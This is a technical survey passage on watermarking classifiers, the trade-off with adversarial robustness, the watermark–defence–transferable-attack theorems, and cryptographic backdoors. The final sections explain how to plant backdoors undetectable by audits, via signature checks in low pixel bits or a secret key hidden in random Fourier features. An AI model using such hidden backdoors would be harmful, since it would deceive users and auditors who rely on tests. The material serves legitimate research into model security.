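When a thief trained a copy on the marked model's outputs, the copy labelled 54% of the triggers correctly on MNIST and 56% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 6% and 8% for triggers from an unrelated dataset. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that the watermark carried over. But the MNIST copy was not robust, with only 0.3% accuracy under direct attack, so an ordinary model trained independently of the owner's might also label more than half the triggers correctly. Copies that were themselves adversarially trained scored higher, at 68% and 60%, but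 this would also be expected if robust models generally label these triggers more accurately. Without scores for independent models, we can't tell how much of the 54% comes from the watermark.

### Hard pictures with correct labels

A trigger can be an unusual kind of picture instead of an altered copy of an existing one. *Domain Watermark* (2023), a method for protecting datasets, modifies some training pictures so that a model trained on them learns to correctly classify an unusual kind of picture that other models get wrong. Zhu and colleagues used the same principle to replace the older watermarks whose harm they had measured.

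They wanted triggers that are difficult but have an obvious correct label. The triggers also had to look like ordinary data, because a thief can screen incoming queries. Namba and Sakuma demonstrated an attack that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, to remove a suspicious pattern from a picture before the stolen model receives it.

Zhu and colleagues make the triggers with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. They tell it which class to draw, so the correct label is known in advance, and interfere at three points to make the result fool a classifier:

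1. **The starting noise.** They adjust the noise so that the finished picture raises the classifier's loss. Tracing the effect back through every denoising step would take too much computation, so they treat that part of the gradient as a constant. This changes broad features such as shape and composition.
2. **The denoising steps.** After each step they nudge the unfinished picture in the direction that raises the loss, which also changes its texture.
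3. **The finished picture.** They apply further attack steps, each followed by a little denoising to keep the picture realistic.

They then select pictures for quality and for their ability to fool other models too, and train the model to label them correctly.

These triggers shouldn't create the shortcuts that made the older watermarks harmful. The model can classify a strange-looking dog correctly by learning more about dogs, which doesn't help an attacker. Correct labels alone don't prevent shortcuts, though. Weng and colleagues' stickers were correctly labeled but still became a backdoor because they appeared on only one class. The diffusion-made triggers share no pattern that points to one class, so the network can't learn that kind of shortcut from them.

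The results on Imagenette are consistent with this. The single alteration of up to 200 pixels succeeded on 2.5% of pictures for marked models and 2.4% for unmarked ones. Alterations tailored to each picture succeeded on 21.2% for marked models, compared with 32.4% for unmarked ones. The marked models labelled 98.0% of untouched pictures correctly, 0.3 percentage points less than the unmarked models.

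The triggers may not account for the whole result. To help the watermark carry over to copies of the model, Zhu and colleagues also changed how the model learns from its whole training set. They erased random patches of the pictures and penalised the model when its answer changed, and they favoured weights that keep working after small disturbances. Either change could make a model more stable even without a watermark, and the comparison with unmarked models doesn't separate their effects from the effect of the triggers.

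Both attacks also change only a few pixels. The main comparison includes neither an L-infinity attack nor a model given full adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether robust training leaves the mark alone. In a separate, more relevant test, fine-tuning the marked model on adversarial examples cut its watermark accuracy from 100% to 56%. The margin-based watermark fell to 25% and MEA-Defender's to 32%, so the new mark lasted best. An owner might be able to keep the mark by repeating the triggers during adversarial training, as Szyller and Asokan did.

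Randomized smoothing affected the new triggers much less than it affected ordinary adversarial examples. This is encouraging for certified adversarial robustness, but neither this team nor the studies of the other designs discussed here report a certified radius for a marked model.

### Does the mark reach a stolen copy?

Zhu and colleagues gave the thief the original training images and the marked model's outputs for them. The resulting copies had a watermark accuracy of 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Imagenette. Of the older schemes, MEA-Defender came closest, with a nearly equal 87.8% on CIFAR-10 but 71.8% on CIFAR-100 and 49.3% on Imagenette.

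The watermarks differ more in how they reach the copy. MEA-Defender's model mislabelled about 5% of its own CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the margin-based model about 12%. A thief who queries with those pictures copies the errors and picks up the watermark too. When Zhu and colleagues removed the mislabelled pictures from the thief's queries, MEA-Defender's watermark accuracy in the copies dropped to 30.4%, and the margin-based scheme's dropped from 78.6% to 53.4%. The diffusion-based watermark doesn't depend on such errors, since its model labelled every training picture correctly. The team claims that older marks last because they damage the boundary, and these results are better evidence for that than the attack rates on Imagenette.

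The results changed little with a bigger network. With EfficientNetV2, a more modern design than the 18-layer network in the main tests, copies kept about 80% watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10. The team did not report how easily the larger marked model could be attacked.

### Would a strong independent model pass the test?

A model can come to label difficult pictures correctly without copying anyone. To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues generate a second set of difficult pictures, equal in number to the triggers, that still fool the marked model after training. The score that counts is

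accuracy on the triggers − accuracy on the controls

A model that is good at difficult pictures in general should do well on both sets and score near zero, while a copy should do well only on the triggers. The correction worked for unmarked models, which scored −1%, 0.2% and 0% on the three datasets.

The method may work less well for stronger models. The owner picks controls that are still difficult for a trained model, whereas the triggers only had to be difficult before training, so the controls may be harder on average. An independent model of middling strength could then get many triggers but few controls right and be mistaken for a copy. A weak model would fail on both sets, and an excellent one would pass both. The published scores don't settle whether this happens, because the unmarked models were probably of the same modest strength as those the triggers were designed to be difficult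 for.

A thief who knows the method could also exploit the correction by generating difficult pictures with a diffusion model and training the stolen copy on them. If the copy still got every trigger right but also learned to label 70% of the controls correctly, its score would be only 30%. Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning and a filter for unusual queries, but not this attack.

The judging rules would also have to change. Adi and colleagues' judge accepts only triggers with wrong labels, so a judge of correctly labelled triggers would have to rely on a pass mark instead. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set one: the highest score among independently trained models, the lowest score among known copies, or the average over both groups. Independent models' scores on correctly labelled triggers depend on the state of the art, so a pass mark that is safe one year may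 wrongly flag independent models a few years later.

Dishonest owners could also cheat more easily. With correct labels and a control set, they wouldn't need transferable adversarial examples. They could just register moderately difficult pictures as triggers and nearly impossible ones as controls, and every competent model would then score like a copy. The judge could guard against this by testing many independent models, including strong recent ones, on both sets.

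### Marking the answers after training

If a watermark harms adversarial robustness by changing what the network learns, an owner could add the mark after training has finished. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a method for predicting which protections can share a model. They sort protections into those that change the data before training, those that change the training itself, and those that act on the finished model or its answers. For a protection A followed by a protection B, the rules are:

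- If both act at the same stage, they clash when B changes the whole model or dataset, because B then overwrites A's work.
- If they act at different stages, they clash when A relies on a weakness that B guards against.

A trigger set added to the training data relies on backdoors. Duddu and colleagues count adversarial training as a protection against backdoors, so they predict a clash. Szyller and Asokan did find one, but the predicted reason is wrong, because adversarial robustness suffered, not the watermark. Duddu and colleagues' rules for protections applied at different stages cover damage that a later protection does to an earlier one, but not the reverse. The rules also ignore perturbation size, although Duddu and colleagues cite the larger-budget triggers as a combination that works.

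They scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible pairs and on clashing pairs. It was right about seven of eight pairs with published results, a balanced accuracy of 90%. They had used earlier results to design the method, so the 30 pairs they tested themselves are a better test. It was right about 27 of these, a balanced accuracy of 81%. All three errors were clashing pairs that it had classified as compatible. Different settings resolved one of these clashes, which raised the balanced accuracy to 86%. A simpler rule, that protections are compatible if they act at different stages, scored 40% on the published pairs and 36% on the new ones.

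One of the new pairs combined adversarial training with *DAWN*, which marks a prediction service's answers by deliberately falsifying 0.2% of them. A copy trained on the answers learns the false ones. Duddu and colleagues tested robustness with several versions of AutoAttack, tuned to avoid the attack failures that make a weak defence look strong.

| | Fashion-MNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training only | 76.6% | 37.4% |
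| Accuracy under attack, with marked answers as well | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Watermark accuracy in the copy, marked answers only | 100% | 78.1% |
| Watermark accuracy in the copy, with adversarial training as well | 100% | 81.0% |

The network had to sort face photographs from the UTKFace dataset into people under 30 and everyone else. Neither protection weakened the other. The apparent gain in robustness probably comes from differences between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why marking the answers afterwards would make the network more stable.

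This combination avoids the conflict because the network carries no mark. A thief who steals the weights gets a clean model, and the owner can't use the falsified answers to prove anything. The service's customers still receive some wrong answers. If the service decides separately for each slightly altered query whether to falsify the answer, an attacker who tries small variations of one picture will get a false answer after about 500 attempts on average, so the service would not be adversarially robust even though the network would be. To prevent this, the service has to treat nearly identical queries alike, but then it gives wrong answers for some pictures and all their close variations.

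Duddu and colleagues note that a clash in their experiments does not prove that two protections are incompatible in principle, since other settings might reconcile them. Their successes are likewise limited to the models they used, a two-layer convolutional network and a 16-layer one. Apart from Imagenette, the robustness tests of these designs used images at most 48 pixels wide, and no team tested a large language model.

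## Does theory prove that one must exclude the other?

Only a theorem could show that a watermark and adversarial robustness are incompatible in principle. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task a computer can learn has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack consists of queries that look like ordinary data yet fool every defender within a stated budget.

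"At least one" allows both, so the theorem does not prove that a watermark rules out a defence. The two do rule each other out under some budgets, but a defence in the theorem's sense is quite different from stability under small input changes.

### Alice, Bob and their budgets

The theorem concerns a task, not a particular network or training method. A task consists of a distribution D over inputs and a correct labelling h, which gives each input one of two labels. D and h are drawn at random from a known collection, to represent what a learner doesn't know beforehand. The players can't read h, but they can draw labelled examples. The error err(f) of a model f is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from D, and ε is the highest error that still counts as accurate, say 1%.

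Alice sends test queries and Bob responds to them. In the watermark definition, Alice owns the model and Bob is the suspected thief, while in the defence definition, Bob owns the model and Alice attacks it. Each player is a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, with a limited number of gates. That number is roughly the number of elementary steps in the player's computation, and it also limits how many examples the player can read. Circuits can carry out any algorithm, so the results cover neural networks, input filters, fine-tuning and methods nobody has invented yet.

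Alice sends her queries as a batch x of q inputs, and err(x, y) is the fraction of the answers y that are wrong.

A **watermark** exists if some Alice with S_A gates can produce a model f and a batch x that meet four conditions. Bob receives x and white-box access to f, and returns answers y.

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε with probability at least l.
- Uniqueness: some circuit for Bob with as many gates as Alice achieves err(x, y) ≤ 2ε with probability at least c. This circuit stands for someone who trained a model independently.
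- Unremovability: every circuit for Bob with at most S_B gates achieves err(x, y) ≤ 2ε with probability at most s.
- Undetectability: for every circuit with at most S_B gates, the probability of a given yes-or-no output differs by at most s/2 between Alice's batch and a batch of ordinary inputs.

Alice therefore recognises a copy by the number of mistakes it makes on her batch. An independent model makes few, while a thief's model makes many, whatever the thief does to it within the budget.

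In an **adversarial defence**, Bob trains f and sends it to Alice. She studies it and replies with a batch. Bob then sets a flag b, with b = 1 if he suspects an attack.

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε with probability at least l.
- Completeness: on a batch of ordinary inputs, b = 0 with probability at least c.
- Soundness: for every Alice with at most S_A gates, the probability that err(x, f(x)) > 7ε and b = 0 is at most s.

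Bob may refuse suspicious queries. His model can be wrong about every input in the batch as long as he flags it as suspicious, but the completeness requirement means he can't flag everything.

In a **transferable attack**, Alice sends Bob a batch of queries but no model. Every Bob with at most S_B gates must answer more than a 2ε fraction of the batch incorrectly with probability at least c, and the batch must be undetectable in the same sense as a watermark's. Ordinary adversarial examples transfer only sometimes, but here one method of generating queries must work against every model Bob could build.

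The theorem applies to any budget S large enough that about √S / log S gates suffice to learn the task. At least one row of this table then holds.

| | Alice's budget | Bob's budget | Guaranteed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | grows more slowly than √S / log S | marked model is accurate: at least 42%; independent model passes: at least 87.5%; thief passes: at most 79% |
| Adversarial defence | grows more slowly than √S / log S | about S | model is accurate: at least 98%; ordinary batch goes unflagged: at least 54%; attack succeeds: at most 46% |
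| Transferable attack | S | S | defender fails: at least 12.5% |

Different rows may hold for different input lengths, so formally, one of the three exists for at least a third of all lengths.

### Every removal attack is a candidate defence

The proof works because removing a watermark and defending a model are nearly the same task. To remove Alice's watermark, Bob needs correct answers to queries that the marked model gets wrong. Any method that gives him those answers also lets him detect the queries, because he can compare its answers with the model's and flag the queries when the two differ too often.

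Głuch and colleagues turn this into a game between two players, Alice and Bob, each a circuit with about √S / log S gates. Alice chooses a model and a batch of inputs. A coin toss decides whether Bob receives the model with her batch or with ordinary inputs, and he answers the inputs and decides whether to flag them. He wins on Alice's batch if he answers accurately or flags it, and on ordinary inputs if he answers accurately and doesn't flag them. He also wins if Alice's model is inaccurate. Since one player's gain is the other's loss and there are finitely many circuits of a given size, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a best randomised strategy. Bob's probability of winning when both play these strategies is called the value of the game.

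A best strategy might mix an astronomical number of circuits, but Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that a nearly best one needs to mix only about the logarithm of the number of circuits available. There are at most about 2^(3s log s) circuits with s gates, so a mixture of roughly s log s of them is enough. A single circuit that contains them all has about s² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore limits the losing side to about √S gates, while the winner's mixed strategy needs up to S.

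If the value is at least 19/24, Bob has a defence. He trains a model f, sends it to Alice, and runs his game strategy on the batch she returns, which produces a second set of answers y and a flag. He raises an alarm if the flag is set or if f and y disagree on more than 3ε of the batch. On ordinary inputs, f errs on about ε of the batch and y on at most 2ε, so they should disagree on no more than 3ε. If Alice finds a batch on which f errs on more than 7ε and y on at most 2ε, they disagree on more than 5ε, so Bob raises the alarm.

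If the value is below 19/24, Alice has a strategy for producing queries that no small Bob can reliably answer or detect. If an independent party with S gates could answer her batch of queries accurately, wrong answers point to a copy of her model, and she has a watermark. If no such party could, the queries alone are a transferable attack, and her model plays no part in it. The theorem covers detection of this attack by circuits of S gates, but the written proof only shows that circuits of about √S gates can't detect it.

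### The price of the square

Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem. Against an attacker with budget T, a defender with a budget of about T² can build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions, and failure at T² is evidence that the task admits transferable attacks. The inference from failure is hasty because there are two other possible explanations. The task may have a watermark instead of a defence, which the theorem allows, or nobody may have found the right circuit, since the proof shows that one exists without giving a practical way to find it. Głuch and colleagues suggest that algorithms for solving large games step by step, with neural networks in place of circuits, could do the search, but they leave this to future work.

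Squaring also makes the amount of computation very large. Against an attacker who performs 10¹² operations, which takes a modern graphics card less than a second, the defender would need 10²⁴. And because the theorem assumes that about √S / log S gates suffice for learning, S has to exceed the square of the number of operations used in training. If training takes 10¹⁶ operations, S is more than 10³². Practical defences use far less computation. The seven-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues takes roughly eight times as much as ordinary training.

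The guaranteed probabilities are weak too. An independent model passes Alice's test at least 87.5% of the time, but a thief may pass up to 79% of the time, so the test could be useless as evidence of ownership. Bob's defence must clear at least 54% of ordinary batches and may miss up to 46% of attacks. Bob must still do better than chance to meet both limits, because flagging batches at random would clear ordinary batches and miss attacks at the same rate.

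The undetectability condition is loose enough to weaken the third option. With s = 19/24, a circuit is allowed to tell Alice's batch from ordinary data about 70% of the time. Suppose that the correct labels outside the range of ordinary data are random, so nobody can learn them from examples. Alice could send a batch of such inputs 39% of the time and ordinary data otherwise. Every defender would fail often enough, and no detector would exceed the limit, although anyone could easily recognise the odd batches. A task can therefore fall under the third option without having the deceptive queries its name suggests.

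### An attack hidden by encryption

Głuch and colleagues build a proper transferable attack, even though one would expect harder queries to be easier to notice. They use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and produces an encrypted result.

The inputs are points on a circle. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle in two, and a point's label is the side it lies on. Half of the examples appear in the clear, and the other half are encrypted together with their labels. A model can answer an encrypted query by running its classifier under the encryption. With ε = 0.01, the attack goes like this:

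1. Alice spends about 1/ε = 100 units. From roughly that many unencrypted examples she locates the line with an error of about 1%.
2. She picks points in a narrow strip around her estimate of the line, which covers about 1% of the circle, and encrypts them. Half of her queries are of this kind, and the other half are ordinary points in the clear.
3. Bob spends up to about 1/ε² = 10,000 units and learns the line better than Alice did, but he still has an overall error of about 10ε², or 0.1%.
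4. Bob's mistakes all lie close to the line. Within Alice's strip they make up about 0.1% / 1% = 10% of the points. Since half of her queries come from the strip, he gets about 5% of the batch wrong, which is above the limit of 2ε = 2%.

If the points were unencrypted, Bob would see them clustered around the line and flag them. Encryption makes them computationally indistinguishable from encrypted points elsewhere on the circle, meaning that the two differ in principle but no algorithm within the budget can tell them apart. Alice also needs the unencrypted half, because without it she could not locate the line and so could not choose difficult points.

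These figures come from a proof sketch that leaves out constants, and at ε = 0.01 the constants reverse which party needs more gates. The full theorem gives Alice 1,000 / ε^1.3 gates and Bob 1 / (100ε²), or about 400,000 and 100 at that error. Alice needs fewer gates than Bob only when ε drops below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The claim that a weaker attacker can fool a stronger defender is therefore about how gate counts grow as the required error shrinks, and it does not describe a task with 1% error.

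The example also lies outside the main theorem, which assumes one correct label per input. An encrypted query has many correct answers, because the same label has many valid encryptions. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives an example that fits the theorem and needs only ordinary public-key encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can easily learn the task by copying the visible bit. Alice sends inputs whose visible bit is random and independent of the encrypted one. Without the private key, Bob can't tell whether the two bits match, so he is wrong about half the time.

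A similar weakness can be added to any task by appending an encrypted 0 to every natural input and defining the correct label so that an encrypted 1 would reverse it. Natural data never contain an encrypted 1, so models learn to ignore the appended ciphertext. Alice attacks by replacing it with an encryption of a random bit.

Cryptography is more than a convenience in these constructions. Głuch and colleagues prove that any transferable attack yields ordinary and adversarial batches that differ statistically but that no circuit within the budget can tell apart. Such pairs are normally enough to build a pseudorandom generator, a basic component of encryption, but the standard construction doesn't carry over automatically because producing these batches requires labelled examples from the task. The result still suggests that only computationally complex tasks have transferable attacks, though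 it assumes tighter parameters than the main theorem provides. Neither paper shows that recognising objects in photographs is complex in this sense.

### The watermark becomes unnecessary

In the current version of their paper, from October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that when the stronger party has a quadratic advantage, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or an adversarial defence. They note that the watermark is no longer needed as a third option.

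This follows from the original definitions. Unremovability applies to every small Bob, including one who discards Alice's model and answers using only what he can work out himself. If every small Bob fails on Alice's batch, the batch also fools every small defender who never had the model. A watermark in this sense is therefore already a transferable attack on defenders of Bob's size. It counted as a separate option only because the 2025 theorem required a transferable attack to fool defenders with S gates. The new theorem requires the attack to fool only defenders with about √S gates.

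That is an odd property for a watermark. Adi and colleagues' triggers work because only the marked network has memorised their labels. In the theorem, the thief fails because they cannot get correct answers to the queries from any source, so the watermark depends surprisingly little on the secret in the model.

### Tasks with many correct answers

Neither theorem applies to generative tasks, where an input can have many valid outputs. Both proofs rely on detecting errors by comparing two sets of answers. When each input has one correct label, a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. But two different replies to a language model prompt may both be good, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

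Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence that publishes a fixed model, at somewhat less than a quadratic gap. Each question contains a point in a long computation that can only be done step by step. A valid answer to a question at level ℓ must advance the computation by at least √ℓ steps, and can serve as the next question. The attacker feeds the published model its own answers until it fails, which takes at most about √S rounds, and then encrypts the question it failed on so that the defender can't see the question's level.

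This attack defeats any fixed model, because the model's training ended at some point in the computation. A defender who waits for the query can continue the computation from there, under the encryption, for about √S more steps. No attack with a budget of order S fools that defender, so no transferable attack exists either. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task is artificial, but it shows that computing after the query arrives can protect a system in a way that no fixed model can. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss relate this to experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in 2025, in which reasoning models generally became harder to attack when they computed for longer. It remains open whether every generative task has an attack or a defence once the gap is quadratic.

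### Tasks with a defence against everyone

For some classification tasks the answer is much more definite. The VC dimension of a class of labelling functions measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2^d possible labellings from functions in the class. The lines through the centre of a circle have VC dimension 2 because they can label some pair of points in all four ways, but no three points in all eight. The number of examples needed to learn a class to error ε grows roughly as d/ε.

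Głuch and colleagues show that tasks of bounded VC dimension admit a defence against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. (In a clause of its own, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a related game about planted backdoors.) The defence uses Rejectron, an algorithm that Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, designed for test inputs that an adversary may choose freely:

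1. Bob trains a model f that fits all his labelled examples, and then receives the batch of queries.
2. He searches the class for another function that also fits every training example but disagrees with f on as many of the queries as possible.
3. If the disagreement exceeds a set fraction of the batch, he rejects the disputed queries and searches again. Otherwise he stops.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that each round rejects more than the set fraction ε of the queries, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The method works because the correct labelling h is in the class and fits the training examples. If f were wrong about too many of the remaining queries, h would qualify as the next dissenting function, and Bob would not have stopped. On ordinary inputs, functions that agree on a large training set seldom disagree much, so Bob rejects few queries.

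Głuch and colleagues have Bob flag the whole batch if Rejectron rejects more than a fraction 2ε/3 of it. This meets each condition with probability at least 1 − ε and limits the undetected error rate to 2ε instead of 7ε. A transferable attack on a defender with these resources is then impossible, because it would have to cause an error rate above 2ε without being noticed.

The guarantee has two demanding conditions. Głuch and colleagues assume that Bob can efficiently find the best-fitting function in the class, which can be very hard for a flexible class. He also needs about d log²(d) / ε³ labelled examples, and a batch of the same length. For a VC dimension d of one million and an error ε of 1%, that is hundreds of trillions of examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Głuch and colleagues note that standard bounds of this type fail to explain the performance of deep networks.

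### Does a watermark coexist with that defence?

To show that a watermark and adversarial robustness can both exist for one task, Głuch and colleagues describe a watermark for a class of VC dimension d. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100d², and the correct labelling marks exactly d of them, or one in 100d, as positive. Alice draws on the order of d/ε examples, picks about 1/ε positives from them, and trains a model that labels those positives negative. With probability 1/2 she sends these numbers as the batch, and otherwise she sends ordinary inputs. A thief with only d/100 gates is very unlikely to have seen any of her chosen numbers, so they look to him like any other inputs.

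The argument that this thief can't remove the mark is sound in outline, but the uniqueness step looks doubtful. Uniqueness requires an independent party with Alice's budget to answer her batch accurately at least 98% of the time. The published proof treats the batch as a random set of numbers, on which an accurate model makes few mistakes. But Alice's numbers are all positive, and positives are so rare that a model can get nearly all of them wrong and still be accurate overall. A model that labels every number negative has an error of only 1/(100d). The independent party's examples cover a tiny share of the 100d² numbers, so they will usually miss Alice's triggers, and the party will have no more reason than the thief to label those triggers positive. Unless another argument repairs this step, Alice's test would flag an independently trained model about as often as a stolen one, and the example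 would not show that the two properties can coexist.

Suppose it can be repaired. The thief in this example has at least several hundred times less computing power than Alice, ignoring constant factors, and too little to learn an accurate model. The defender who runs Rejectron can easily learn one. Since the watermark holds against a Bob with little computing power and the defence needs a Bob with more, both would be possible for the same task, but under different limits on computing power and with different models.

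A robust watermark and an adversarial defence exclude each other when their budgets match. Suppose Alice has the same number of gates in both definitions, Bob does too, and Bob's defence limits undetected errors to 2ε. When Alice gives him a marked model and her batch, Bob ignores her model, trains his own defended one and runs it on the batch. Either his answers have an error of at most 2ε, so he has removed the mark, or his model raises a flag, so he has detected the test. If the defence works with high enough probability, one of the watermark's conditions must fail. This contradiction doesn't apply to the main theorem, which reverses the budgets by giving Alice more gates than Bob for the watermark and fewer for the defence. Its defence also permits errors of up to 7ε, so both could hold in the range above 2ε.

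Any watermark of this kind requires the thief to have less computing power than Alice. Uniqueness means that somebody with Alice's computing power can answer her queries, and unremovability means that nobody with the thief's computing power can reliably do so. This restriction is reasonable, since a thief who could train an equally good model would have less reason to steal one. But someone who adapts a stolen model may have plenty of computing power and lack only the data, and the number of gates alone describes such a thief poorly.

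None of these results settles whether one model can have both properties. The definition of a defence covers only attackers who don't know the owner's triggers. A watermarked model could meet this definition if finding the triggers took more computing power than the attacker had. Backdoors based on digital signatures are designed to make triggers that hard to find.

### How close the definitions are to real systems

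Many deployed watermarks fall outside the theorem. Its undetectability condition requires triggers that look like ordinary inputs even to someone who holds the model. Głuch and colleagues credit Adi and colleagues' scheme with undetectability on empirical grounds, but a simple filter could separate its abstract swirls of colour from photographs of trucks and frogs, so its triggers don't meet the formal definition. Designs with correctly labelled triggers, such as frontier stitching and Zhu and colleagues' generated pictures, fall outside for a different reason. The theorem assumes that a copy answers the triggers wrongly and an independent model answers them correctly. In these designs the copy answers correctly and the independent model answers wrongly, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

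The theorem's defence differs from adversarial robustness. A classifier that mislabels every attacked picture still counts as defended if Bob reliably notices the attacks. That may be acceptable for a service that can refuse a request, but not for a car that has to interpret a road sign. Bob also raises a single flag for a whole batch, so he doesn't learn which inputs to distrust. Tramèr proved in 2022 that, for small perturbations, detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly if the amount of computation is ignored. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss point out that his result doesn't apply in their setting, where the inputs are arbitrary, the players have limited resources and the defender is judged on how often it raises flags.

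Conversely, the theorem's attacker doesn't have to stay near an ordinary picture. Alice could collect untouched photographs that the model gets wrong and send a batch with an unusually high share of them. A certificate that the model's answers are stable within a small radius of a picture doesn't protect against that.

The error limit of 7ε is also generous for models that already make many mistakes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 6.4% of untouched pictures wrong, so its limit would be about 45%, well above its error of about 25% under the four standard attacks. If the two-label definition is extended to ten classes, this model would count as withstanding those attacks without flagging any pictures, even though they fool it on nearly a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

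## Can a secret backdoor sit in a model that passes every robustness test?

It can, if the tests only query the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier. Anyone with the secret key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input that triggers the backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan applications. For a fee, the company could later tell applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that approval is guaranteed. The bank could measure the model's accuracy on fresh data and run every known attack without detecting the backdoor.

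An honest owner could use the same mechanism as a watermark. Its triggers lie very close to ordinary inputs, which the distance argument rules out for an adversarially robust model, so whether the model is robust in practice depends on who can find the triggers.

### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor triggered by a simple checksum. In CIFAR-10, for example, a picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The trainer divides them into 512 groups of six and draws a secret string of 512 bits. Each bit sets whether the values in one group must add up to an odd or even number. If all 512 groups match, the model returns whatever label the trainer wants, and otherwise it runs the normal classifier. Any given picture matches by chance with probability 2⁻⁵¹², so accuracy stays the same. The trainer can make any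 picture match by changing at most one value in each group by 1.

Anyone who reads this network or collects enough altered pictures can find the string and use the backdoor too. A digital signature prevents this. A secret signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that fits only that message. A public verification key lets anyone check whether a signature fits. In a secure signature scheme, someone who has the verification key and has seen signatures on many messages of their choice still can't efficiently produce a new signature. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

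The backdoored classifier h̃ treats each input as three blocks of bits, (w, y, σ), and runs a signature check alongside the original classifier h:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the label y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the key holder writes the desired label into y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. With two classes and an n-bit signature, at most n + 1 bits of the input change.

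The backdoor is black-box undetectable, so no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h by querying it. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding such an input amounts to forging a signature. Even someone who reads the code of h̃, including the verification key, can't find such an input.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Copying a signature to another picture fails because the signature covers the rest of the input. Many classifiers also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, so the definition compares an attacker who has seen backdoored inputs with one who hasn't. The proof shows that the second attacker can always do as well as the first by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the model, and making as many backdoored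 inputs as the first attacker saw.

### A 512-bit signature in a small picture

Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces signatures of 64 bytes, or 512 bits. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, hid such signatures in the lowest bits of pixel values. Each bit changes a pixel value by at most 1, so the signature moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1/255 in L-infinity, an eighth of the usual budget. In L2, it moves the image by at most √512 / 255, or about 0.09. On average, half of the bits already match, so the L2 distance is typically about 0.06. Four more bits can specify any of the ten labels and hardly change these figures.

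Suppose the developer of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison had added such a check. The model's scores on unaltered pictures and under the standard attacks would stay the same. Those attacks improve a picture step by step. A signature with one wrong bit fails as completely as one with 300, so the attacks would get no feedback on whether they were getting closer to a valid one. But the holder of the signing key could make the model misclassify every picture in the test set.

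Ngo and colleagues tried the attack on an 18-layer network, though not on an adversarially trained one. A valid signature cut accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. When they put the signature in the wrong place in the picture, accuracy didn't change. The attack needs the pixels to reach the model intact, since resizing or compressing a picture would scramble its lowest bits.

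However, their version seems to lose non-replicability. The signed message contains a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's true label, but not the picture itself. Anyone who obtains one backdoored picture could therefore copy its message and signature into other pictures, and the check would accept them.

### Hiding the key in the random numbers

A signature check is plain to see for someone who reads the model's code. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is white-box undetectable, so that even an efficient algorithm with all the weights and the training data can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. It works for a particular kind of network, which uses random Fourier features:

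h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training only chooses the weights wᵢ. The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding up the products. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution. A dishonest one proceeds like this:

1. The trainer picks a secret vector k in which most entries are zero.
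2. The trainer draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half.
3. The rest of the training follows the prescribed procedure exactly.

Adding k to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by almost an odd number of half-turns. A half-turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. The proof requires that the sum not be too close to zero, because the products are only approximately half-integers.

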